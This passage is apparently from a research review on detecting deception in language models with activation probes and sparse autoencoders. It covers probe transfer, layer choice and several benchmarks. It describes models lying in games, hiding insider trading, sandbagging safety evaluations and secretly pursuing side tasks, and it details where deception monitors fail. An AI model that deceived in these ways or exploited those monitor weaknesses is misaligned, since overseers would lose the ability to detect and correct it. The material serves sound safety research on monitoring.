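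Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who chooses among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, by picking the one that does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and tested whether the chosen method did better on test data. This avoids comparing the best of many SAE probes with one ordinary probe, which would favour the SAEs because the best of many is partly luck. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

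The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to 5% of the examples, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. For almost every task, accuracy also kept rising, mostly smoothly, as the number of features grew, which is consistent with the tasks depending on many features rather than one or two.

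SAE probes also generalized worse to new kinds of input. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. It had captured the English words rather than the concept a user would want it to detect in both languages.

Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that took each feature's highest value across all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried this method. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, their SAE probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token, through learned weights.

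In parallel, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect users with harmful intentions, a task closer to safety monitoring. They tested their probes on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen before. An ordinary linear probe on the full activation reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this new material. Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. The researchers had expected SAE probes to generalise better, because they thought a probe with few inputs would have less room to pick up accidental patterns.

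These results may not reflect flaws in the SAEs themselves. In a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary by two of the researchers behind the 113-task study, one reader argued that even a perfect SAE could do worse than an ordinary probe. The model may not represent some tasks as features at the tested layer, and other tasks may depend on a great many features. An ordinary probe can then combine thousands of weak clues, which a probe limited to 16 features can't do. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't help someone building a monitor, because if detecting deception takes thousands of weak clues, a handful of features will fail however good the SAE is. Other small selections could still work, since Yoo and Skapars found 8 to 15 principal components on which a deception probe transferred well.

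SAEs did help check the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that one of their best features responded to question marks, and found that only their harmless prompts contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a set of human and AI texts, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They could also find it with an ordinary probe, but the SAE made it easier to see. Deception datasets could easily contain similar flaws, so builders may want an SAE to check their data even if the final monitor reads the full activation.

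### What SAEs leave out

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and what it leaves out may include the signal the monitor needs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured this loss by training a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. The AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on new kinds, or 0.039 when the SAE had received extra training on chat data.

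If the scores follow bell curves, the fall from 0.999 to 0.951 means d′ drops from about 4.4 to 2.3, and the share of harmful prompts the probe catches at a 1% FPR drops from 98% to about half.

An SAE is most likely to miss rare features, for the same reason that PCA misses them. Training an SAE minimises the average squared error, and leaving out a rare feature raises that error only by about the small variance the feature adds. An SAE with a limited number of features reduces its error more by using them for common patterns.

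In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 present in each activation. The most common features appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. They trained four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 features. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active features, recovered 43%. Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were common ones.

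An SAE can miss many features and still score well because many features are rare. In this setup, the rarer half, 1,600 features that each appear in fewer than one in about 2,200 activations, make up only 0.7% of all feature occurrences. An SAE could miss all of them and lose less than 1% of the variance.

The test may be harder than reading features in a real model. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, interference is typically about 0.45 times the strength of a feature, compared with 0.16 in the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions. But interference alone doesn't explain the missing rare features, because the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

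Using real activations, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they held some parts at or near random values. Sparse probes scored 0.72 on the ordinary SAEs and 0.69 on the partly random ones. So a sparse probe can do fairly well on SAE features even if the SAE has learned little about what the model represents.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report a more hopeful result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, SAEs of increasing size recover the true features in order from most to least common. They tested the theory's predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 features reappeared in all five larger SAEs, as expected if the features are real and larger SAEs only add rarer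 ones.

If they are right, larger SAEs can learn rarer features. For example, if the rth most common feature appeared in one of every r activations, an SAE with 131,072 features would learn features that appear as rarely as about once in 131,000 activations. But the theory assumes that training comes close to the best possible dictionary, and most of the SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment fell far short of that.

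Prevalence here means prevalence in the SAE's training data, which the builders control. They could train an SAE on data with a much higher share of deception than ordinary traffic. As with PCA on a balanced dataset, this would help only with the kinds of deception they thought to include.

A feature missing from the dictionary is still present in the activation. SAE features that point in similar directions capture some of it, and the rest remains in the error, the difference between the activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. A monitor that archives SAE features could therefore also store some random projections of the error. This idea comes from the theory, and none of the studies above tested it.

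### Features labelled as deception

Builders with no labelled examples of deception could search an SAE's dictionary for a feature called "deception" and read that, but the feature's label can be wrong. Labels usually come from a language model, which looks at texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its label described it as the names of researchers and scientific authors.

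A convincing label is also weak evidence that a feature matters to the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on models with random weights, which have learned nothing, often get label-quality scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. A feature can also respond to words associated with a behaviour rather than to the behaviour itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) chose features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. When they inserted a few words typical of reasoning into text without reasoning, 45% to 90% of the features became active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Similarly, a "deception" feature could respond to the word "lie" in an honest sentence and stay inactive during a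 smoothly worded lie.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) placed models partway through a party game in which admitting a hidden role would probably mean losing. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma 2 model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature labelled as secrecy was reliably active.

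The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related features up and down in Llama-3.3-70B, and the model kept lying. They could stop it from mentioning bananas by adjusting a feature for bananas in the same way. This doesn't rule out using the deception-related features to detect lies, since a feature can accompany lying without causing it. The study is preliminary, with only two trials for some models.

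In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared overall patterns of SAE features in a simulated insider-trading task. The patterns clearly separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But making the trade is not the same as lying about it, and the features that differed most had labels about securities regulation and trading, so the patterns may reflect trading rather than deception.

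Two other studies found features that do change with deception, but the features in both may be responding to something else. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) identifies a few SAE features that are strongly active when the prompt tells a model to be truthful and nearly inactive when it tells the model to deceive, or the reverse. These features might be responding to the instruction, which a model that deceives on its own initiative would not receive. A LessWrong post, *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession*, used 3,573 pairs of responses in which a model either hid or admitted an objective its developers had trained into it. The two responses in a pair differ in content, so the features could be responding to that difference.

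SAE features have not done better in direct comparisons on deception either. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, got better results on deceptive behaviour with ordinary linear probes than with SAE probes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear gain from SAE features over full activations in Gemma-2-27B.

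## How many directions carry deception in language models

A linear probe scores activations along a single direction, and on a given test one direction can detect deception very well. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) showed this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They tried two training sets, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and one of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

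The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. One reason for caution is that the 1% refers to chat that has nothing to do with deception. If scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.96 means a d′ of about 2.5, and a threshold that catches 95% of the deceptive responses would then flag about 20% of the honest responses in the same test. (This is an inference from the published figures.)

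These probes don't settle how many directions carry deception, because that could mean how many a probe needs for one dataset, how many contain any trace of the signal, or how many still work when the kind of deception changes. People building a monitor care most about the directions that work across kinds of deception, since they can't list in advance every way a model might deceive.

### One dataset needs one direction

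A linear monitor for a single dataset needs only one direction (M = 1) if its builders have the best weights. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B for each of ten deception datasets, using part of the dataset for training and the rest for testing. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

A linear probe computes one weighted sum, so it reads one direction in the full activation space even when it uses several dimensions. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and concluded that many weak features together, rather than a single direction, carry deception. One dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes on five or more recovered the signal. Weak, scattered features make the probe's direction harder to learn, but they don't increase the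 number of scores the monitor needs.

### Removing directions until the signal disappears

Researchers use iterative nullspace projection to count the directions that contain any information about deception. They train a linear probe, delete its direction from every activation, and train a new probe on what is left. They repeat this until the newest probe does no better than guessing.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) applied iterative nullspace projection to six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote arguments for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained linear probes to tell the two apart from the last token's activations, removing the direction each probe found before training the next. Erasing the signal took about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 in both a 14-billion-parameter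 Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

Deception may not fill a hundred dimensions, and a monitor may not need to read that many numbers to detect it. *LEACE* (2023), named after a method for erasing a concept from activations, proves that linear probes fail completely exactly when the groups have the same mean activation. With two groups, this requires removing only one vector, the difference between the two means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that LEACE therefore removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no label, measured after whitening.

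Iterative removal takes more rounds because it deletes the probe's direction, which usually differs from the direction of the shift. In the invented example, deception raises only x₁, and the best probe computes 26x₁ − 25x₂. Deleting that direction leaves the perpendicular one, 25x₁ + 26x₂, which still contains some of x₁. The d′ falls from 1.07 to 0.15, so some signal remains after the first round. Deleting x₁ instead would have removed all the signal in one round, because x₂ alone has a d′ of zero.

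With few training examples, each probe is mostly noise and removes even less. If each new probe has a correlation of 0.2 with what remains of the shift, each round removes 4% of the remaining squared length, and about 13% of the original length is left after 100 rounds. A single shift could therefore produce a count of 100. Larger models also have wider activations, which leave more room for badly estimated probes, and this may explain part of the difference between 20 rounds and 100. Both points are inferences that Boxo and colleagues did not test.

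The removal count therefore sets no minimum for M. It measures redundancy, which slightly helps a monitor that reads only part of the activation. If dozens of directions at right angles to each other each detect deception better than chance, a partial reading that loses some of them will probably keep others. The remaining signal may be far too weak to use, though, since the later probes in such a series are barely better than guessing. Boxo and colleagues also warn that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not capture true deception.

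### Truth, negation and a second dimension

Whether one direction works everywhere is an older question, which researchers first asked about truth. Probes that had learned to separate true from false statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" failed on negated ones such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to a second dimension. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from the topic and other background, the activation is then roughly

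t·g + t·p·q

The direction g reflects whether a statement is true, with the same sign for affirmative and negated statements, while q reflects truth with a sign that flips under negation. True and false statements therefore separate along g + q when they are affirmative and along g − q when they are negated.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn something like g + q. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false statements is then proportional to (g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|². If g and q are equally long, the gap is zero, and if q is longer, the probe ranks false statements above true ones. Its AUROC on the training data would not show either problem, because that data contains no negated statements.

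After separating the two directions, Bürger and colleagues classified lies that Llama-3-8B told in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. They found the same two-dimensional structure in Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B. A monitor built this way still needs only one number, the score along g. But its builders need examples of both affirmative and negated statements to find g, and reading more of the activation space would not replace those examples.

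In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether g might be a mixture of features that vary separately in other kinds of text. Bürger and colleagues could not rule this out, and later tests on a wider range of lies suggest that the worry was justified.

### Failures across kinds of lie

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions performed close to chance on most of the datasets. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. On this dataset, the benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12, which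 means it rated an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 88% of the time.

An AUROC of 0.12 is as far from chance as 0.88, so the probe picked up a strong signal but had the wrong sign. *Beyond Liars' Bench* found the same reversal in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Probes trained on other kinds of lie scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on the denials, and a two-dimensional probe modelled on the work of Bürger and colleagues was no better. Probes trained on half the denials and tested on the other half scored about 0.95, although they had the advantage of reading the model's reaction to a follow-up question.

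The LessWrong post *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* describes another reversal, in which probes trained on role-playing tended to score sandbagging responses lower than non-sandbagging ones in all five models tested. Multiplying the scores by −1 raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to flip the sign requires labelled examples of sandbagging, however much of the activation the probe reads.

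Al Zami and colleagues measured how much probe performance drops when the dataset changes. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the five others, and 6 of the 30 pairings scored below chance. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth raised the average to 0.850. Performance also depends heavily on the layer. The instruction-trained probe that fails on denials at layer 20 reaches 0.936 at layer 40.

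They then built a direction without labelled lies. They had the model play 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters and subtracted the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. This one direction averaged 0.916 across the same datasets. It also did better than single-dataset probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but it failed on Qwen2.5-72B, with an average of 0.453.

It isn't clear that this direction represents deception. When the denials were excluded, a direction built from flattering and non-flattering characters, none of them deceptive, scored slightly higher than this one on Llama, at 0.936 against 0.917. Every method also performed poorly at the strict thresholds required for a real monitor. When Al Zami and colleagues let each of six detectors flag 1% of a dataset's honest answers, none caught more than 47% of the lies on average on any of the four models.

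Reading too little of the activation space can't fully explain these failures. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, which let the detector use everything the model computes. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new kinds. Combining more datasets did not help. Detectors did transfer between two tasks in which the model pretended to lack an ability, so transfer seemed to depend more on a similar surface form than on a common intent to deceive.

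Detection also depends on how the model came to lie. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors work better on more capable models when a prompt tells the model to lie, but that every activation-based detector does much worse when developers have trained the model to lie.

Other changes hardly affect detection. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000. It also reports transfer between model families, though its checks for the effect of response length gave mixed results. A direction that detects lies in a language with different words and a different script can therefore still fail on a different kind of lie in English.

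### A probe for each kind of deception

If different kinds of deception have different directions, builders can try to match a probe to each kind. Natarajan and colleagues did this with targeted instruction pairs. Each training example was an instruction to be honest or dishonest, followed by a factual statement fed to the model as its own response. They dropped the last five tokens so that the activations stopped before it was clear whether the statement was true, leaving the probe to learn the effect of the instruction.

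Researchers wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies, along with many general pairs. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice among three layers explained 3%. The instructions mattered just as much on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
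|---|---|
| Generic honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 targeted probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain came on a dataset where models under pressure contradict facts they have learned. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC there from 0.374 to 0.697.

The 0.797 is biased upward, because the researchers picked each dataset's best probe by its results on that same dataset. To check how much of the result was luck, they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset and tested all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe was the best again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 kinds but was among the three best for only 8. Knowing which kind of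 deception to expect helps in choosing a probe, but it doesn't reliably identify the best one.

The 16 probes also overlap a great deal, and their scores fall into four groups. The tightest group, which includes evasion, exaggeration and white lies, has an average correlation of 0.85. M would still be tiny whether a monitor received all 16 scores per activation or one from each group.

The main drawback of using several probes is that they raise more false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags a case when any probe crosses its threshold, and it must flag fewer than 1% of honest cases overall. If deception produces a signal with a d′ of 4 on one probe, a monitor with only that probe catches it 95% of the time. With four probes, each needs a stricter threshold, and the monitor catches the signal about 88% of the time. With 16, the rate falls to 78%. These figures are inferences that assume scores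 are normally distributed and the other probes don't help detect the signal.

### Shared and specific directions

So far, probes have seemed to transfer poorly between pairs of datasets. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that poor transfer doesn't rule out a single direction that works on every dataset. A probe trained on one dataset may combine that shared direction with one specific to the dataset, and fail on other datasets because of the specific part.

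Researchers tested truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added a dataset of sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and an inverted dataset, where the prompt asks for false statements, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked on the other four but barely beat chance on the two added datasets, with AUROCs around 0.55 (chance is 0.5). A probe trained on the inverted dataset scored 0.28 on the ordinary truths. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best individual probes.

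That last result is weaker evidence for a common deception signal than it seems. Suppose ten kinds of deception shift activations in ten completely unrelated directions, each with a d′ of 3.5, which gives an AUROC of 0.993. Adding up the ten probes produces a single direction with a d′ of 3.5/√10, or 1.1, on every kind. Its AUROC is 0.78 throughout, although the ten kinds have nothing in common. On an eleventh unrelated kind, it would do no better than chance. (This calculation is an inference and assumes noise of equal size in all directions, as after whitening.)

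In the experiment, the joint probe lost much less than this, which suggests that the kinds overlap. Ying and colleagues tested for overlap directly by doing iterative removal in stages. They first removed five directions found by training on all the datasets together. The first of these classified logical statements with 85% accuracy and insider trading with 100%. They then removed directions shared by only some of the datasets. Finally, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

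The number of directions removed at each stage means little, by the argument from LEACE. The pattern of transfer is more informative, and it shows that some directions are shared between kinds of truth while others are specific to one. When the researchers completely erased one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data but stopped transferring to some of the other datasets. Many directions therefore seem to be shared by a few kinds of truth but not all.

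They also found a way to predict how well one probe transfers to another's dataset. The angle between the two probes' weights explained only 56% of the differences in transfer, because most of the 8,192 dimensions vary so little that weights there hardly affect the score. Accounting for variance raised this to 98%. The corrected measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its strong link to transfer is not surprising. It also can't predict how well a probe will transfer to a new kind of deception, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

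These findings are fairly reassuring about how many dimensions a monitor must read. If builders know k kinds of deception, the k mean shifts span at most k dimensions. If the background is also the same for each kind, k suitable scores keep the full d′ for every kind, so ten kinds would need ten numbers rather than thousands. This follows from the formula for the best linear probe and isn't a published result. But the calculation covers only the kinds the builders know about, and the directions can move when developers train the model further. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

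### Choosing components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars asked whether a probe would transfer better if they restricted what it reads. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four of the datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. They trained probes only on the role-playing responses, with 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones left after they dropped the ambiguous ones. They tested the probes on sandbagging and two insider-trading tasks. In the first insider-trading task, the model reports on a trade and may hide that it used inside information. In the second, it has already hidden this and is asked to confirm that it used none.

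A probe on all 4,096 coordinates had an AUROC of 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging. It had 4,096 weights and only 231 training examples, so it could easily have learned accidental features of role-playing.

Next they kept only the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. Probes trained on each test dataset using those 100 components scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 on held-out examples. So the signal was still present after the reduction from 4,096 numbers to 100, and the role-playing probe failed because it weighted those numbers badly.

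They then searched for better subsets of components. Starting from none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the result on labelled examples from the test dataset, and stopped when the improvement fell below 0.001. The weights always came from the role-playing data. The search selected about 15 components for the reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. On examples not used in the search, these subsets performed nearly as well as the probes trained on the test dataset.

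The confirmations left little room for improvement, so the table shows the two harder tests. The shares caught are conversions that assume bell curves.

| Probe | Reports: AUROC | Reports: caught at 1% FPR | Sandbagging: AUROC | Sandbagging: caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all coordinates | 0.706 | 6% | 0.606 | 3% |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 26% | 0.662 | 4% |
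| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 40% | 0.832 | 17% |
| Trained on the test dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 43% | 0.869 | 23% |

Simpler ways of choosing components did not reliably work. Choosing the same number of components by variance matched the search only on the confirmations. Choosing the components that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily did about as well as using all the coordinates. Ten of that probe's 15 most heavily weighted components were among the top 12 by variance, compared with only 3 of the 35 entries on the search's lists.

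Even choosing the components that best separated honest from deceptive responses in the test dataset worked poorly, with a below-chance result on sandbagging. A likely reason is that a component helps only if deception shifts it in the same direction in the role-playing data and the test data. If the shifts are opposite, the weight learned from the role-playing data has the wrong sign, and the better the component separates the test cases, the more harm it does.

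Some of the selected components may agree in sign by luck. No component appears on all three published lists, and the two insider-trading lists share none. Five components appear on two lists, but random picks of the same sizes from 100 components would produce about four such overlaps. The search may therefore have found three sets that each suit one dataset rather than one set that captures deception in general.

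The strongest evidence against pure luck comes from a selection of components that used no test data. For each component, Yoo and Skapars showed OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, which 19 components received in both runs. One of these contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and another picked up the guarded wording of public relations.

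On the reports, a probe on these 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the full-width probe and the search, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%. It beat both a probe on the 19 components with the highest variance and a probe on the 81 components that the model had not selected. The ratings were far from perfect. One component that the search had chosen for two datasets got a 3 because it seemed to be mostly about medical leave. The study covers only one model, one layer and one training set.

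Reading fewer numbers helped here because it kept the probe from using misleading ones. This is a reason to choose carefully which components get a weight, but not to discard the rest. Each of the three tests favoured a different handful of components, all among the same 100. Builders who archive all 100, rather than only today's best 15, can choose again when they obtain examples of a new kind of deception. Even 100 may be too few for an archive of ordinary traffic, because Yoo and Skapars computed their components from data in which most of the responses were deceptive.

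## Which layers and token positions to read

Yoo and Skapars took all 100 of their components from one layer, and most deception probes read only one layer. People building a monitor must choose from dozens of layers and hundreds or thousands of tokens, as well as choosing which coordinates to read. Choosing layers and tokens differs from choosing coordinates because a random sample of coordinates from one activation gives some information about the rest of that activation, but much less about other layers or tokens.

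### Why one layer doesn't stand in for the others

Other layers may differ from the one a monitor reads, because each layer adds the results of new computation to the residual stream. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained probes on truthful answers, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the probes could have learned to track either. Probes at middle layers still identified the correct answer when the model's output differed from it, but at later layers the probes' scores reversed. The middle layers plausibly reflect the model's information about the correct answer, and the later layers reflect what it is about to write.

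Researchers usually choose a layer by training a separate probe at every layer, as *Understanding Intermediate Layers using Linear Classifier Probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed, and keeping the best one. But the best layer depends on the evaluation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports selected layers ranging from 18 to 36 for several lie probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Moving one of them from layer 5 to layer 36 raised its score on one evaluation from 0.51 to 0.96 and cut its score on another from 0.29 to zero. The standard procedure, which selects a layer using validation data, had picked layer 5, where the probe was weak on most of the evaluations.

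The best layer can also change with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* used linear probes to look for signs that a model recognises a test. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the probes worked best at late layers in the smaller models and at early layers in the larger ones. A relative depth that works in a small model therefore may not work in a larger one.

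### Two depths, seven probes and four kinds of lie

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared layers 20% and 66% of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They chose the first because the Liars' Bench benchmark uses it, and the second because Boxo and colleagues had found deception easiest to detect in the middle-to-late layers.

They tested on four of the benchmark's datasets. In the first, the model hides that it knows the user's gender. In the second, it tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In the third, it denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In the fourth, it picks a wrong multiple-choice answer in a harmful context. The table gives the AUROC at 20% depth, then at 66%.

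| Probe | Hidden gender | False claims about itself | Denied knowledge | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.64 → 0.31 |
| Difference between averages | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.44 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.62 → 0.31 |
| Separate truth and negation directions | 0.41 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.64 → 0.32 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.41 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.82 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.64 → 0.31 |
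| Quadratic (adds products of coordinates) | 0.47 → 0.38 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.16 → 0.12 | 0.52 → 0.38 |
| Follow-up question | 0.43 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.12 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| Follow-up question, trained on the same dataset | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.75 → 0.82 |

The follow-up probes read the last token after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. The probe in the last row was trained on half of each test dataset and scored on the other half. The other probes were trained on separate data.

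On the denials, probes trained on other data failed at both depths. Reading deeper helped most probes on the hidden gender and the false claims, but on the wrong choices it hurt every probe except the one trained on the same dataset. The deeper layer still seems to hold at least as much of the signal about the wrong choices, but weights learned on other datasets seem to rank the examples in reverse. The logistic probe's AUROC at that layer was 0.31, and flipping the probe's sign would raise it to 0.69, which is better than the 0.64 at the early layer. The same-dataset probe also improved with depth, though the comparison isn't exact because it reads a different token. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may wash out the surface features that reveal the wrong choices, but that would give an AUROC near 0.5.

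The best training data also changed with depth. Of the kinds of lie that Moustafa and colleagues added to the training set, omissions gave the highest average AUROC at 20% depth and exaggerations at 66%. A mixture of omissions, exaggerations and fabrications was never the best choice. A fall from 0.64 to 0.31 is large enough to take seriously, but small differences mean little because the depth results cover two layers of one model, without significance tests.

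The researchers also compared ordinary activations with SAE features at layer 31 of 46 in Gemma-2-27B. The AUROC averaged over the seven probes was 0.53, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.51 with ordinary activations on the four datasets, in the order of the table, and 0.51, 0.67, 0.42 and 0.51 with a dictionary of 131,072 SAE features. Changing the layer in Mistral made far more difference than switching to SAE features did in Gemma.

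### Combining several layers

If no single layer is best for everything, a monitor could read several. The benefit depends on how correlated the background noise is across layers. The noise may be correlated because the residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next.

Suppose a monitor reads one score from each of two layers, and each score alone has a d′ of 2. If the noise in the two scores is independent, the best linear combination has a d′ of 2.8. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9, the best combination has a d′ of only 2.05, so the second layer is nearly redundant. The input numbers are invented, and the results are inferred from the formula for the best linear probe.

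Now suppose the second layer contains the same correlated noise but no signal. Subtracting most of its score from the first layer's score cancels much of the noise and raises d′ to 4.6, while averaging the two scores lowers d′ to 1.0. A probe trained on all the layers together can learn this subtraction, but an average of separately trained probes can't.

Anthropic's production monitor uses a probe to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and trained a linear probe on it. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get round the model's safeguards, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read all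 the layers, and reading fewer layers consistently gave worse results.

Even an all-layer probe takes very little computation compared with the model. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screened every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the new system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, down from 23.7% for the previous one.

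Kramár and colleagues used Gemini probes that read one layer, and they list not comparing these with all-layer probes as a limitation. Neither company's results show what reading extra layers would add to deception detection.

The largest test on deception so far is *Telling FIBS* (2026), by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model should have known to be false. They trained four kinds of probe, all reading the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Two kinds, one linear and the other a small neural network, read a single token, scored each layer separately and averaged the scores. The other two read all six layers and many tokens jointly.

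They then tested the probes on agents that secretly pursued a side task while doing the user's work. After each step, the monitor asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". On most of the larger models, the four designs came within 0.05 AUROC of one another. On Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was wider:

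| Probe on Kimi K3 | What it reads | AUROC | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over layers | Six layers, one token | 0.89 | 43,014 |
| Neural network, averaged over layers | Six layers, one token | 0.94 | 11.0 million |
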